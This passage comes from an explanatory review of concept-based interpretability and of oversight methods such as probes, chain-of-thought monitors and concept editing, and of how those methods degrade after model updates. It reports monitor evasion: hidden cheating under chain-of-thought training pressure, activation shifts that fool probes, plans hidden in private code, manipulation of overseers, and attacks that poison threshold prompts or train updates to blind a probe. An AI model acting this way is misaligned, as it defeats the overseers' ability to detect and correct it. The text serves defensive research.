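The columns use different sets of tests, so only scores within a column are comparable. Before instruction training, the six other models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is 11% behind. After instruction training, the five other models average 45.4, and the gap is 26%. The claim of "about 10%" fits the base model but not the instruction-trained version, which is closer to what people would use. The comparison models are also fairly old, released between 2023 and early 2025.

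It is hard to say how much of either gap the concepts caused, because Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model trained without concepts. Steerling-8B differs from those models in other ways. It used less compute, and its main training data contained little mathematics or code. Its training schedule hid too many of the tokens late in the run, which lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter from its best. A further round of training on 150 billion tokens repaired much of this, raising its score on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%.

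A controlled test measured the effect of one addition, training the model to respond when someone amplifies a concept. This addition changed the model's scores on five benchmarks by at most 1.6 percentage points, some up and some down.

### From 8 billion parameters to frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable at any time, are far larger than Steerling-8B. The main reason for optimism is that the concept module's share of the parameters falls as models grow. Madsen and colleagues estimate that it would be under 1% in a frontier model.

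That estimate assumes the library stays the same size. The company hopes to reach millions of concepts, and at the current number of parameters per named concept, a million of them would need roughly as many parameters as all of Steerling-8B. A compressed format, like the one the company already uses for unnamed concepts, would greatly reduce this number. But the overhead becomes negligible only if the same vocabulary is enough for a much more capable model.

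The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which is part of how today's strongest models are trained. Steerling-8B went through supervised instruction training only after pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, and the model may develop its own ways of solving them, so this seems a likely stage for a fixed vocabulary to hold a model back, if it does at all.

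Average loss is also a poor measure of this kind of harm. Suppose an idea with no human name matters for one token in a million, and a model without that idea has a loss 5 nats higher on each of those tokens. Its average loss would rise by 0.000005 nats, which no scaling study could detect, even if those tokens contained the model's most valuable discoveries.

The study is good evidence that developers can add a large named vocabulary to a mid-sized language model without ruining it, which was far from obvious beforehand. It is weak evidence about frontier models, especially since the developers are measuring their own product.

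### Whether the names are recognisable

The human study of Steerling-8B's library was stricter than an approval test, and it found the names at least as good as those people wrote. In the first round, participants had to write names themselves, and 27% of the 303 responses called the words a borderline case.

In the second round, the raters didn't know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. They gave the library's name at least 4 out of 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for names written by people. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the library's name to the human one with a probability of 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66).

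This is decent evidence that people can understand most entries, but it can't show that the list is complete. The participants saw only concepts already in the library, which was built from tags on existing text and so couldn't include a concept nobody had written about.

Madsen and colleagues measure how well a model's concepts match their names by listing the tokens that each concept's vector makes most likely and asking a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well those tokens fit the name. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 before instruction training and 3.81 after. Among the smaller models, the score rose with compute in both families that had concepts, and the amount of training text mattered more than the number of parameters. This trend is more convincing because the training objective in these runs did not directly reward the match.

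It is unclear how far the trend will continue. One fit for the diffusion models levels off at 3.92, barely above Steerling-8B's score, but its 90% interval extends to the maximum of 5. During Steerling-8B's main training run, the score peaked near 4 in the first third and fell to 3.73. Even with a perfect score, where every name fits its vector, the model might still depend on concepts that have no name.

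### Ideas that people have no words for

Bricman concedes that a capable model may outgrow a fixed dataset and that its translations may be too long or too dense to follow. These problems matter most for new ideas. The model can explain a new idea in existing words, but some explanations might fill several textbooks. Reading one 150,000-word textbook at 250 words a minute takes ten hours, and an overseer may have only seconds to read.

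Bricman compares limits on length or specialist language to measures that limit an AI system's impact on the world, because both restrict what the system can do. He expects the limits to create competitive pressure, since a rival might switch them off in the hope of finding something as original as AlphaGo's move 37. A constraint that lowers performance only slightly on average could still be hard to keep if the rare ideas it excludes are the profitable ones.

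Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim instead conclude from the same difficulty that people will need new words to understand AI systems. Some would name machine concepts that people have to learn, and others would name human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good word should be general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. As a proof of concept, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

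Both of these words stand for something people already understood, so the demonstration covers the easier case. It is harder for people to learn a machine's concept, as the grandmasters' mixed results with AlphaZero's concepts suggest. Like Bricman's learned code, new words also don't constrain the model if its own behaviour determines what they mean. A workable compromise might be to update the vocabulary only between versions of a model, after people have tested what each new word means.

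### Leaving room for unnamed concepts

Steerling-8B's developers allow for missing concepts by giving the model roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts, about three times the number of named ones. After the extra training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token. The developers found no measurable gain from using five times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. This doesn't show that 101,000 are enough, because the residual channel could carry whatever was still missing.

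With this arrangement, an overseer can see how much a particular unnamed concept raised the score of "German", but not what the concept means. Researchers can name it later by studying the inputs that activate it. They then face the usual problems of interpreting a finished model, although they know that the concept contributes to the output.

Unnamed channels thus solve the performance problem but leave oversight to be dealt with later. That may be acceptable if an overseer cares about a short list of known dangers and the model represents those dangers under their names. It is much less reassuring if the danger is one nobody anticipated. The developers regard the fixed library as a first version and would like people to be able to add to the vocabulary and audit it.

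### Adding concepts while the model is in use

Chat-CBM, a system by He and colleagues, lets users add a concept that the model's designers never listed. It identifies named concepts in a picture and turns those with a score above 0.5 into words. An ordinary concept bottleneck proposes a few possible answers. A large language model with frozen weights then reads the concepts and some worked examples and picks one of the answers. The language model can also receive a description of each possible answer.

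In one case, the system mistook a crested auklet, a seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet because it had wrongly identified the eye and the bill as black. The user could correct those colours, as in any concept bottleneck. The user could also type that the bird has a forward-arching feather on its head, which was not among the listed concepts, and doing so changed the system's answer to crested auklet.

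With this design, accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, one point below the classifier with no bottleneck. On the animals it reached 96.4%, better than that classifier, and on the blood cells it fell from 98.8% to 98.6%. Some of the improvement probably comes from what the language model already knew about birds and animals, which an overseer can't inspect in a list of concepts. The written analysis that accompanies each answer may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

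The feather example works because the user can see the feather and has words for it. If a chatbot's assessment of a cover letter relied on something its overseer had missed, the overseer wouldn't know which concept to add. Chat-CBM therefore helps when the concept list is too short, but not when people lack the concept they would need to add.

### Finding concepts in the model and then naming them

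A group led by Antonio De Santis at MIT starts from the concepts that a trained image model has already learned, according to Engineers Ireland, the professional body for Irish engineers. A sparse autoencoder picks out the features that matter most for the task. A language model that can process images then describes each one in plain words and marks which training images show it. The researchers use these labels to train a bottleneck, insert it into the original model, and limit it to five concepts per prediction.

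On tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, this approach was more accurate than the best existing concept bottlenecks, and its concepts suited the images better. That supports the idea that using concept lists written in advance causes part of the loss in accuracy. But De Santis says that models without the constraint still perform better, and his group has not yet solved leakage.

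With this method, people no longer choose the model's concepts in advance, so an important one can't be missing merely because they forgot to list it. However, every concept still needs a description in ordinary language. If the model had a concept like the one behind move 37, the describing model would probably give it the nearest familiar label, and the overseer would have no warning that the label fit poorly. The limit of five concepts makes explanations easy to read but excludes some of what the original model used.

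### Whether capable systems will share our concepts

All of these repairs may be unnecessary if capable systems end up with much the same concepts as people. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, any sufficiently capable system that acts in the same world will converge on certain ways of dividing it up. For example, "tree" is a useful category for almost anyone predicting what happens in a forest. If the hypothesis holds for the concepts that matter to oversight, a human vocabulary would restrict the model little because it would use those concepts anyway.

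Tying a model's internal concepts to human-readable ones sacrifices almost nothing if the model would have formed those concepts anyway, but it makes every prediction harder if they conflict with the concepts the model would otherwise form.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Steerling-8B can't serve as a test, because its training supplied the human labels from the beginning. In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered many human concepts on its own, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also developed some that the world's best players had to be taught.

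Those players did learn some of the unfamiliar concepts, so perhaps people would have found them eventually. But if a model reaches a concept thirty years before people do, its overseers will have no word for it during those years.

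## Where in deployment the oversight acts, and how well it works there

An accurate label for a concept helps an overseer only if a person or program reads it in time to change something. That can happen at four points during deployment.

| Point | What the overseer reads | Who or what decides | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the forward pass | Concept scores or a translated activation | A user, or a rule that someone set in advance | The concept's value, and through it the output |
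| Between reasoning and action | A plan that the model wrote, or one translated from its activations | A person or a second model | Whether the action goes ahead |
| Across all traffic | A probe's score for every request | A threshold, then a person for the flagged cases | Whether the request gets an answer |
| At each update | The probes' results on stored prompts | The developers | The probe, its threshold or the new model |

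Probes have the clearest link to a public product. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites Kramár and colleagues as stating that the Kramár team's findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's language model. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in pre-release audits. The evidence for concept bottlenecks, Concept Layers, Steerling-8B's steering and RECAP comes from experiments, and a full representational tether is still a proposal.

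### Changing a concept while the model runs

Koh and colleagues' 2020 concept bottleneck model already let users correct a concept's score, as the recruiter did with the score for written English in the hiring example. It is harder to know whether an edit changes only what the user meant to change.

In one test, Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from their classifier of Yelp reviews because people in different places disagree about what is expensive. This changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive on 2,726 test reviews. According to a separate model trained to detect whether one text implies another, 2,162 of these reviews (79%) clearly described something as overpriced.

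The edit mostly affected the right reviews, but 564 others changed too. The checking model may have misjudged some of them. The correction step in training may also have mixed general dissatisfaction into the score for "overpriced", in which case removing that score would also improve the verdict on a review about a rude waiter. The test doesn't show how many reviews stayed negative because of price.

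A user can also set a rule once and leave it running. In Bidusa and Markovitch's interface, the user lists some concepts and a discount factor, and the software multiplies those concepts' scores by the factor on every later input. The researchers lowered the score for "Economy" this way, and suggest that a company could do the same with political concepts in software that filters job applications. Such a rule can run without anyone watching it, but its errors then go unseen.

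### Editing a model that writes text

Edits are harder to make in a text generator, because its unnamed channel may duplicate a named concept such as "sports".

Sun and colleagues dealt with this by training a small classifier to identify the concept from the unnamed channel alone, while training the channel so that the classifier does no better than chance. With four news topics, the ideal result is that the classifier gives each topic a probability of 25%.

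They then set one concept's score to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and had another classifier judge whether the text matched the concept:

| Type of text | Concepts | Match by chance | Match without the opponent | Match with the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
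| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

The opponent makes a large difference, which suggests that an unnamed channel can undo an edit unnoticed if developers don't counter it. Even with the opponent, 5% to 24% of the texts missed their target, even though the concepts are very broad. Writing quality also fell on some datasets. On Yelp reviews, the text's perplexity under Llama 3 8B was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues consider such gaps unimportant because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

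The chatbot has four concepts: a harmless request, a harmful request, a harmless reply and a toxic reply. It classified requests correctly 99.96% of the time, and its replies followed users' edits to the concept scores 91% of the time. The toxic-reply score can be raised as well as lowered, so anyone who can edit the scores can make the chatbot toxic. An operator would have to control access to the concepts as carefully as access to the model's weights.

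Madsen and colleagues want users of Steerling-8B to trace a bad output to a concept and suppress it without retraining. When a user amplifies a concept, the software sets the strength to

γ = τ / max(e·W_y)

where e is the concept's direction, W_y the output layer's list of numbers for word y, and τ the same target for every concept. With τ = 4, a concept that raises its most affected word by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 8, and one that raises its word by 2 gets a strength of 2.

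This calibration equalises the largest direct effect on a single word, but some concepts may still steer a whole reply much better than others. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that, in ordinary language models, the success of steering with a single direction varies sharply from concept to concept. A failure may mean that the direction captures the concept badly, or only that the concept needs a different strength from the default. Steerling-8B's design could help with both problems. But one of the studies the paper reviews found that abstract concepts are often easier to steer than very specific ones, which could make it harder for an overseer to switch off one particular dangerous idea. Anyone using a concept as a safety control would have to test it individually.

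### Human judges and medical images

The people in Sun and colleagues' evaluation judged explanations. Crowd workers saw a concept's name with the texts that activated it most, and rated the match at 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method. When shown explanations from both methods side by side, they preferred the new method's in 50% of cases and the earlier method's in about 29%.

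Nobody in these tasks corrected a model, so the ratings don't show that access to concepts leads to better decisions. A more direct test would give two groups of recruiters the same screening model, let only one group edit its concepts, and compare whom they invited.

Readable concepts are useful in medicine because a model trained in one hospital may rely on cues that are missing in another. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, studied diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the eye. They made examples of each medical concept by pasting patches of diseased tissue onto images of healthy eyes. They made counterexamples by pasting on healthy tissue instead, so that the pasting itself would not reveal which images contained the concept.

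During training, an extra loss term pulls the model's activations towards the directions of these concepts:

1 − cos(h, ĥ)

Here ĥ is the part of the activation h that lies along the concept directions. In the earlier example, h = (2, 5, 1) and the only concept direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), so ĥ = (1.2, 0, 1.6). The cosine between h and ĥ is 0.37, and the loss is 0.63. Training can lower the loss by shrinking the second component of h, the 5, which has nothing to do with the concept.

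In a toy version of the problem, the model had to find squares, and every square in the training images had diagonal stripes. The test images had no such pattern. Models trained with the concept loss did significantly better on these images than models trained without it. Corbetta and colleagues also report better results on retinopathy images with an artificial misleading cue and on images from outside the training distribution.

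The method acts during training, and it was tested on image collections, not on patients in a clinic. No doctor reads or edits a concept while the model is in use. The study therefore supports the idea that human concepts can make a model more reliable under changed conditions, but it did not test whether doctors could catch the model's mistakes.

### Reading a plan before the model acts

For an agent that is about to delete a company's old files, the best time to read its plan is just before the deletion. Suppose the agent has written 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a translator describes the activation at each token in 100 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about seven hours to read all 100,000 words. If a service produced a million such plans a day, reading them all would take about 870,000 people working eight hours a day.

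Reading the description at every fiftieth token would cut the seven hours to about eight minutes, but the reader could easily miss an important passage that falls between two samples. This probably happened in one of Anthropic's measurements of test awareness.

So the first reader has to be a program. The 100,000 words are roughly 130,000 tokens, which a language model reading 5,000 tokens a second would finish in under half a minute, not counting the time the translator needs to write them. If this added half a minute before every step, an agent that takes 200 steps would lose 100 minutes. Checking only the five irreversible steps would cut the delay to two and a half minutes.

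An automated reader can also be wrong, because the descriptions it relies on may be false. Probes can partly check those descriptions. In Dingeto's experiments on Pythia-160M with RECAP, a new probe flagged 93% of the verbalizer's false claims about the chosen words, and 87% of its flags were correct. When an adversary who knew the probe picked the false words most likely to fool it, the probe caught 70% of the false claims.

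A model whose plans people read could also use the text to manipulate them. Bricman concedes that it probably could, but argues that if all the model's thoughts pass through a bottleneck, the intention to manipulate must pass through it too, and an automated system might detect it there. This is another reason to have a program check the text before a person reads it, although the argument depends on a bottleneck that today's language models don't have.

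### Monitoring the written chain of thought

AI laboratories now rely on the reasoning, called a chain of thought, that many current models write out before they answer or act. A second model can read it for signs of trouble, which takes far fewer resources than methods that require access to activations or a special architecture.

The chain of thought is part of the model's computation, because the tokens the model writes become input for the ones that follow. Each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than those layers can handle has to continue through the written tokens. This makes the text something of a bottleneck for long, difficult plans.

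Written reasoning constrains the model only loosely, because later tokens can also draw on the activations at earlier tokens. In the cover-letter case, the chatbot might write "The tense is wrong, so I'll use 'have been'" and leave out its inference that the applicant is probably German. A monitor of written reasoning can check only what the model writes down, whereas a tether that overwrites activations at a true bottleneck would let the model use only what the translation contains.

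Written reasoning also becomes less trustworthy if developers train the model to pass its monitor's checks. Dingeto cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which training against a chain-of-thought monitor led to hidden cheating instead of honesty.

Tethers could be vulnerable to this kind of deception. The fluency penalty favors natural English, whether or not the plan it describes is innocent. If developers made human approval the model's goal, as Bricman suggests, and that approval depended on the translated thoughts, the model would benefit from translations that look harmless. A strict bottleneck would make the deception harder because the real plan would still have to pass through the text, but the model could hide it there in a private code.

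### Probes on every request

Reading every plan in full takes too much computation for a service with millions of users, even if a program does the reading. A probe takes far less. Applying one to an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion to process a single token.

The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every request whose probe score is at or above it. Suppose it flags 1% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests a day, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. At a minute per flag, checking them would occupy 21 people full-time, and over 99% of the requests they checked would be harmless. A larger model could read the flagged requests first and pass only the doubtful ones to people.

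Probes can also miss what they are meant to detect despite excellent test scores. Shire and Kim cite a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which a deception probe had an AUC above 0.998, so it almost always scored a deceptive response above a harmless one. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless responses, the probe still missed 4% of deceptive ones on one dataset.

A model can also learn to evade a probe. Shire and Kim describe earlier work in which fine-tuned models shifted their activations along the direction a monitor measured. In reinforcement learning experiments, monitors that scored each token separately were highly vulnerable, while some that combined evidence from many tokens remained effective.

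### When an update leaves the probe behind

All of this assumes the model stays the same, but developers regularly replace or fine-tune it. A monitor that reads only text can often continue as before. A probe, however, is fitted to one version's activations, and the next version may represent the same concept in a different direction.

In Dingeto's experiments with small models, probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. The information itself was still there. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions and fitted a map between the two sets of activations,

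h_old ≈ A·h_new + b

where A is a matrix and b a list of offsets. After this realignment, the old probes worked as well as before in all nine cases, and nobody had to label any examples.

For example, a probe that reads the first number of an activation returns 2 for (2, 1). If further training rotates the activation by 90 degrees to (−1, 2), the probe returns −1. Rotating the activation back restores the 2. In Dingeto's models, rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, so training had also stretched or mixed some of the directions.

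Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied the same problem on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, then kept the probes fixed while the models went through up to twelve kinds of update.

Some updates only quantized the model, which compresses it by storing its weights less precisely. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves compute by training only small additions to the weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

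| Update | Cases | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Compression was mostly harmless to the probes, but fine-tuning damaged them in nearly half of the cases. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Performance dropped sharply in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. So developers can't assume that all the probes in a safety system will work equally well after the model is updated. Duan could partly predict which probes would fail from features available before testing the updated model, which would help developers decide which probes to check first.

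Realignment repaired the failing probe in all 111 of Duan's attempts. However, Shire and Kim explain that a repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. A probe that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.65 would therefore count as repaired at 0.71, which few operators would accept. Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, which supports Dingeto's finding that the information usually moves rather than disappears.

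### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Duan's main measure was the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A deployed probe also has a threshold, and an update to the model can make that threshold unsuitable without changing their order.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the ranking of requests stays the same, so the AUC is unchanged, but the same threshold now flags 15% of harmless requests. If the update lowers every score by 0.25, the threshold flags only 0.5% of harmless requests and lets more harmful ones through.

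Shire and Kim found that this happens with real updates. They fixed probes and thresholds at a false-alarm rate of 1% and made 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models. In a first set of nine, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In a second set, it doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. (The sets differed both in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompts, so it isn't clear why the first did so much worse.)

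In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For the service with a million requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day, and checking them would take 315 people instead of 21. Yet the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, and Duan's criteria would have passed every probe.

With little effort, developers can check how a new version changes the false-alarm rate. They can keep the harmless prompts that they used to set the threshold, run them through the new version, and estimate the rate from the average and spread of the new scores. Across the layers of the models in the first set, this method caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on the AUC. The method also correctly cleared 90% of the other cases.

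Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts is a similarly simple remedy, and it brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first set. Realignment preserved the AUC but was much worse at restoring the false-alarm rate, which missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case with one of the two mapping methods. Developers who realign a probe should therefore probably reset its threshold too.

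### Attacks on the repair

An attacker can then target the stored prompts themselves. If the threshold is set from 1,000 harmless prompts with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it sits at about the tenth-highest score. An attacker who slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the prompts the probe is meant to catch. When Shire and Kim poisoned 1% of the prompts this way, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

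An attacker who controls the update can be more selective. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harm from the probe and leave everything else alone. This worked for one of the three categories targeted, in three of five attempts, and neither the AUC check nor the false-alarm check detected it. A test on labelled harmful prompts from each category did detect it. That test was added to the study later, so its success is weaker evidence than a planned test would have been, but it suggests that checks on harmless prompts alone are not enough.

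### Keeping content readable

Realignment and new thresholds work only if the new version of the model still holds the content in readable form. RECAP's 64 chosen words partly lost this readability once training continued without the heads. Picking the right word out of the 64 is a harder test than detecting whether a word is present, and accuracy on it fell from 99% to 32% after 250 steps and to 17% after 2,000.

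Accuracy fell by almost the same amount when Dingeto continued training without the heads on new text of the original kind, so the fall came from removing the heads, not from the change of material. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. Restoring the content after it faded would be slower, because in the original training the model still scored close to chance on this harder test after 400 steps.

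A layer of named concepts also needs this care, because changing the layers below it would change what its scores mean. Bidusa and Markovitch therefore advise anyone who adds a second concept layer to place it deeper than the first. If a company later fine-tuned the whole model on its own documents, the layer would still show a score called "Economy", but someone would have to check whether that score still responded to prices.
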